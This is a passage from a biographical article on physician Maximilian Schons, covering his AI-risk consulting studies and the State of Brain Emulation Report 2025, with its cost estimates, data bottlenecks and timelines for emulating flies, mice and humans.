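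Attackers, unlike patients' bodies, also learn from each other. Once someone publishes a working trick, many others can use it, so a clean result may not last. The formula, however, assumes independent attempts and a constant success rate. Even so, thousands of attempts by outsiders would be better evidence than a few by a company's own staff, who, as Schons noted, have a conflict of interest.

The forum post drew no comments. His concerns were still relevant in 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) listed conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, as well as measures that were poorly implemented despite apparent consensus on them. His statistical test would also need an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what limits would be appropriate or how to set them.

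### Work on AI risk

Schons lists no paid post or formal affiliation in AI governance in 2023 or 2024 on his own pages. Lightspeed Grants funded some of the work behind the AI article. He says he had also spent a few months learning about AI, including managing machine learning runs and cyber security workshops. In 2024 he founded a consulting company, MxSchons GmbH, to work on "responsible innovation at the intersection of biotech and AI", in the words of his website. He began the brain emulation project the same month he posted the article.

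The company then took on work about AI risk. For *The 2025 Peregrine Report*, Schons and his collaborators asked 48 experts which projects would most improve humanity's prospects over the next two years if money and talent were no obstacle. He designed the method and led most of the interviews, which produced 208 proposals. The project began as preparation for a Halcyon Futures retreat, where senior participants tested and prioritised the ideas. The experts included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government institutes and outside evaluators, so some had a stake in which solutions funders chose.

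Many of the experts' projects lacked skilled engineers and researchers, so Schons asked whether AI safety funders could hire them from IT consultancies, much as drug companies hire contractors. In *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), Schons, Bermejo and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to examine 403 consultancies with about 3.27 million employees. They estimated that 1,121 of these employees had strong machine learning research skills (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study.

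The estimate is easily skewed by errors because such people are rare. In validation, the method wrongly flagged about 7% of unqualified people. At that rate, it would produce about 240,000 false matches among 3.27 million employees, compared with fewer than 1,000 correct ones. The researchers therefore had to correct the count using prior assumptions about how common such talent is in companies of different sizes. When they applied assumptions meant for consultancies to Anthropic, the method found 9 machine learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which they called implausibly low.

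A practical test gave firmer evidence that at least some consultancies could do the work. Eight firms attempted a three-day task on making an AI model forget selected information. Three scored above 90% and were recommended, and two others were recommended conditionally. Two AI models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 30% and 40% on the same task, but their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

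## The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 and present role

In 2023, the year Alvea closed, Schons first heard people seriously discuss running a brain on a computer, and he thought the idea absurd. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, had just estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost billions of dollars, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons.

In November 2024 Schons and Isaak Freeman set out to write "a really good article" about brain emulation. According to Schons's project page, they soon realised they lacked evidence for half their claims. The literature was spread over hundreds of papers, and the standard reference, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, was out of date. Researchers mostly discussed the real state of the field in private. Schons and Freeman filled hundreds of pages with notes and decided to write a full report.

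### Authors and funders

| Author | Background | Part in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Niccolò Zanichelli | Computational biologist, Amaranth Foundation | Joint first author; researched the first draft and developed it further |
| Maximilian Schons | Physician, MxSchons GmbH | Joint first author; researched the first draft, developed it further and led the project |
| Isaak Freeman | Doctoral candidate, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Researched the first draft |
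| Philip Shiu | Built a fruit fly brain model at the University of California, Berkeley | Gave guidance throughout |
| Anton Arkhipov | Leads work on mouse brain models, Allen Institute | Gave guidance throughout |

All five also contributed research, writing, editing or feedback. Schons coordinated the review and the final version. The team used language models to search the literature, extract data and draft some sections, then checked the results.

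In the October 2025 preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues thank the Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute for funding Freeman, Schons and Zanichelli. The project page instead lists Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute and MxSchons GmbH. The preprint discloses one competing interest, Shiu's shares in Eon Systems. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) added a second, Schons's ownership of MxSchons GmbH, which coordinated the project and administered the authors' funds. The official citation also lists the company as the publishing institution.

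Outside scrutiny therefore came mainly from the experts who reviewed drafts and answered questions. The preprint thanks 39 of them by name, and the website lists the same number. The project page counts 41, excluding the authors. The announcement of the final version on 28 January 2026, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, gives "over 45", which would match the project page's count if it included the five authors. The full report is 175 pages long according to the project page and MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, but "200+" according to MxSchons GmbH's three-page summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

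Sandberg called the report "the most useful quantitative update I've seen" on the roadmap. He co-wrote that roadmap and is one of the report's 39 contributors, so his praise is not independent. Jianfeng Feng, whose human brain model the report discusses, is another contributor. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so few experts are unconnected to the work under review.

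### What the report covers

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 divides brain emulation into three tasks: recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the brain's neurons and the connections between them (a map called a connectome), and building a computer model from the recordings and the connectome.

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 sets a minimum standard for an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, because it could still be inaccurate.

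Language models don't meet the definition of a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Schons has used the word "simulation" inconsistently. He applied it to language models in his October 2025 introduction for newcomers and in remarks quoted by the Allen Institute in May 2026, but in his Asimov Press article he denied that they are brain simulators. He distinguishes language models from emulations in all three.

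The report compares progress in five species:

| Species | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 50% | Complete | Whole nervous system, with limited and often inaccurate movement |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 70–80% | Scanned, with corrections under way | Responses to visual motion |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 1% | Complete for one female and one male | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
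| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | About 1 cubic millimetre | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | About 1 cubic millimetre | All neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

Shiu's fruit fly model simulates how activity spreads along the connections mapped in a connectome. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting firing patterns roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the model reproduced only feeding and grooming, with most of the virtual brain silenced, and it could not fly, learn or court a mate.

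Feng's team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The team based the wiring on an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mainly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons calls the collection of existing models "the world's most disappointing zoo".

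The team also released 24 datasets with 2,086 data points, more than 38 figures and a calculator called the Guesstimator, which itemises the cost of a project for a chosen species and imaging method. Its formulas are public, so anyone can check them or change an assumption. Schons wrote the guide for newcomers. In 2026 he wrote *Building Brains on a Computer* for Asimov Press, based on the report and discussions with more than 50 researchers.

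### The cost of a mouse connectome

To make a connectome, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces or join two together, so people search for these errors and correct them, a step called proofreading. A fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

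In the Asimov Press article, Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a whole mouse brain was $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The share of proofreading in the total of the two follows from the ends of these ranges:

lowest share = 7 / (7 + 0.3) ≈ 96%

highest share = 21 / (21 + 0.2) ≈ 99%

Cheaper microscopes would therefore make almost no difference unless proofreading also became cheaper. Schons describes two ways to achieve this.

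One way to reduce the cost of proofreading is better software. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, was trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to recognise what a real neuron looks like. It scores whether joining two fragments would give a biologically plausible result. Schons calculates that proofreading with PATHFINDER covers 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, compared with about 800 in the Wellcome estimate, an 84-fold improvement. Dividing the proofreading cost by 84 gives $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

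The improvement may be smaller than that. Schons also writes that the Wellcome estimate implied about 100,000 person-years of human labour. For a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres and a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about 2,200 cubic micrometres per hour rather than 800. PATHFINDER would then be about 30 times faster, and proofreading would still cost $230–700 million. The saving would be large either way if the software performs as well on a whole mouse brain as it has on smaller samples.

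That condition is hard to meet because errors accumulate along a neuron. Suppose the software makes a mistake at 0.001% of slices, and a neuron runs for one centimetre through slices 40 nanometres thick. The neuron crosses 250,000 slices, so the software will make 2.5 mistakes on average, and the chance of a perfect trace is about 8%.

The other way is to make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about 20 times its original width, so ordinary light microscopes can show details that previously required electron microscopes. They can also stain particular proteins in different colours. The nonprofit E11 Bio is using this to give each neuron a "barcode", a random combination of 20 added proteins. Software can then match distant pieces of a neuron by colour without following it through every slice.

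Schons writes that barcoding could eliminate the need for proofreading. This may be optimistic for a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. If each protein is either present or absent, 20 proteins give only about a million combinations. Many neurons would therefore share a barcode, and the software would also have to use their positions and shapes to tell them apart.

Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost $200–300 million with proofreading largely automated, and each further one $50–75 million because the microscopes would already be paid for. The Asimov Press article opens with a lower figure, $100 million over about five years, but later puts a first map in the "low hundreds of millions", in line with the guide.

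### Data as the bottleneck

A connectome shows which neurons can influence each other, but not how strong that influence is or when the neurons fire. To set these values in a model, researchers need recordings from living brains, and Schons considers the shortage of such data the main obstacle to emulation. Computing power is a smaller problem. By his estimate, about 20 graphics processors could run a very simple model of a mouse brain, and 20,000 could run a human one, though slowly.

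Recording is much further behind. Current microscopes can follow about one million mouse neurons 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times per second would take 14 billion, or 700 times as many. The three-page summary puts past growth in data collection at about fivefold per decade. At that rate, the wait would be:

10 × ln(700) / ln(5) ≈ 41 years

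The Asimov Press article's figures imply faster growth. In the 1980s, electrodes recorded about five cells 200 times per second, so the recording rate has since risen about 20,000-fold, or 12-fold per decade. At that pace, the wait would be about 26 years. Both estimates fall within the 20 to 50 years that Schons gives in the guide.

Yet he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s. His estimate depends on the untested idea that software could learn to predict a neuron's activity from its shape, connections and proteins. Researchers would record the activity of many small pieces of brain, map the same pieces and train a model on the paired recordings and maps, much as speech recognition learns from audio paired with transcripts. A 2021 study provides some evidence for this idea. It found that the size of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, predicts its strength,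 but predicting the activity of whole circuits is far harder. Schons calls the approach speculative, writes that it "might fail entirely" and proposes spending $50–100 million to test it.

His forecasts assume generous funding and success at each earlier stage:

| Emulation | Date | Cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | 3–8 years from 2025–26 | About $100 million | Not given |
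| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10–20 years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20–50 years |

He adds that the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much.

The estimate for small animals is the best supported, because researchers can already record a large part of a zebrafish larva's brain, but its budget is incomplete. In his guide, Schons requires a faithful emulation to include the growth and pruning of connections and the effects of hormones and similar chemicals. Both would probably need additional experiments, for which his budget has a question mark instead of a sum, so the $100 million is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

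Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for an entire human emulation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the article, where he extrapolates from the mouse that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion. The forecast therefore depends on mapping becoming much cheaper again after proofreading is automated. His broader claim that human-scale emulation is plausible within his lifetime allows for decades of delay, but it still depends on the shortcut around whole-brain recording working.

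### The worm and the Blue Brain Project

Sceptics often point out that scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm's 300 neurons since 1986 and still cannot make a convincing digital worm. To them, this makes emulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain seem hopeless.

Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that current tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings cover half the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt at a digital worm, also had to rely on data from other laboratories. Its former leader, Stephen Larson, said in 2021 that the project could not decide which data to collect next.

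This is a good explanation of why the worm has been hard to emulate for reasons other than its neuron count. It also supports part of the sceptics' case. For almost 40 years, researchers have had a complete connectome and only partial recordings, which have not been enough to emulate the worm. A mouse project would start with the same kinds of data, but its recordings would cover a much smaller share of the brain.

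The other common example is the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent brain. In 2013 the European Union began the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and roughly €1 billion in funding over a decade. Schons acknowledges that several of the original goals proved harder than expected, but credits the work with producing useful tools and data. He argues that conditions have changed because researchers now have complete insect connectomes and far richer recordings, whereas in 2005 they did not even have a computer model of a worm.

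The change is smaller for rodents. The largest mapped piece of a mouse brain is still about one cubic millimetre, so models of larger regions have to guess most of the connections, as Blue Brain did. Schons's stronger answer is to start by spending about $100 million on emulating a fly or fish, where researchers can collect nearly complete data and find out which biological details matter. They could also withhold some of the recordings from the model to see how much accuracy it loses. If the small emulation failed, funders would know before paying for a mouse emulation.

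He also proposes a "brain fab", a central facility that would record, scan and model brains, because university laboratories usually specialise in one step. The facility would fix OpenWorm's dependence on other people's data, but it would also concentrate money in one large project, as the Human Brain Project did.

### Emulation and AI risk

Schons first became interested in emulation mainly because he was concerned about advanced AI. He hoped that AI models built on human thought and behaviour would be more likely to share human values. In the Asimov Press article he writes that he is now less certain, "given the velocity of AI development".

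Schons undertook the Peregrine project because heads of AI companies were predicting transformative AI by 2026 or 2027. His optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, which would be too late to help make that AI safe. Emulation could still help if advanced AI took much longer, or if researchers learned something useful about building safe systems from models of smaller brains, but he doesn't develop either argument.

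He now gives more weight to other benefits. Researchers could try experiments on a digital brain before using animals, study mental illness, or copy the efficient ways small brains solve problems. He also suggests that learning which firing patterns accompany misery or bliss might help people who study whether AI systems have welfare.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten his timelines dramatically. AI can trace neurons, but cutting, staining and expanding tissue take as long as the chemistry requires, and each step depends on the one before. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not preserve any particular person's memories or personality. He left the ethics of emulation out of his work.

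### Talks and present role

In November 2025, between the preprint and the final version, the Foresight Institute recorded a launch talk by Freeman and Schons, *Human vs. Machine & Launch of the 2025 WBE Report*. Zanichelli gave a talk without Schons, *The State of Brain Emulation in 2025*, at the institute's Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico.

In spring 2026, Schons was running MxSchons GmbH from Germany. On its website, the company promises to assemble "the right people" for each project, and several people have worked on more than one. Zanichelli helped design the study of machine learning talent in IT consultancies, and Oliver Evans, who contributed to the brain emulation report, wrote software for the study. The company's page about the study, *Nepenthe*, still listed it as ongoing in March 2026. The company had also shared the Peregrine report with the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving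 and other funders to help them plan their spending on AI safety.

In recent posts on the site, Schons returns to the hiring problems he saw at Alvea. He argues that investors and large foundations meet the needs of their own senior staff, while the mission-driven projects they support struggle to hire mid-career staff. He has also put MeCell, his illustrated map of the human cell for students, into the public domain in English, Spanish, Chinese and German.
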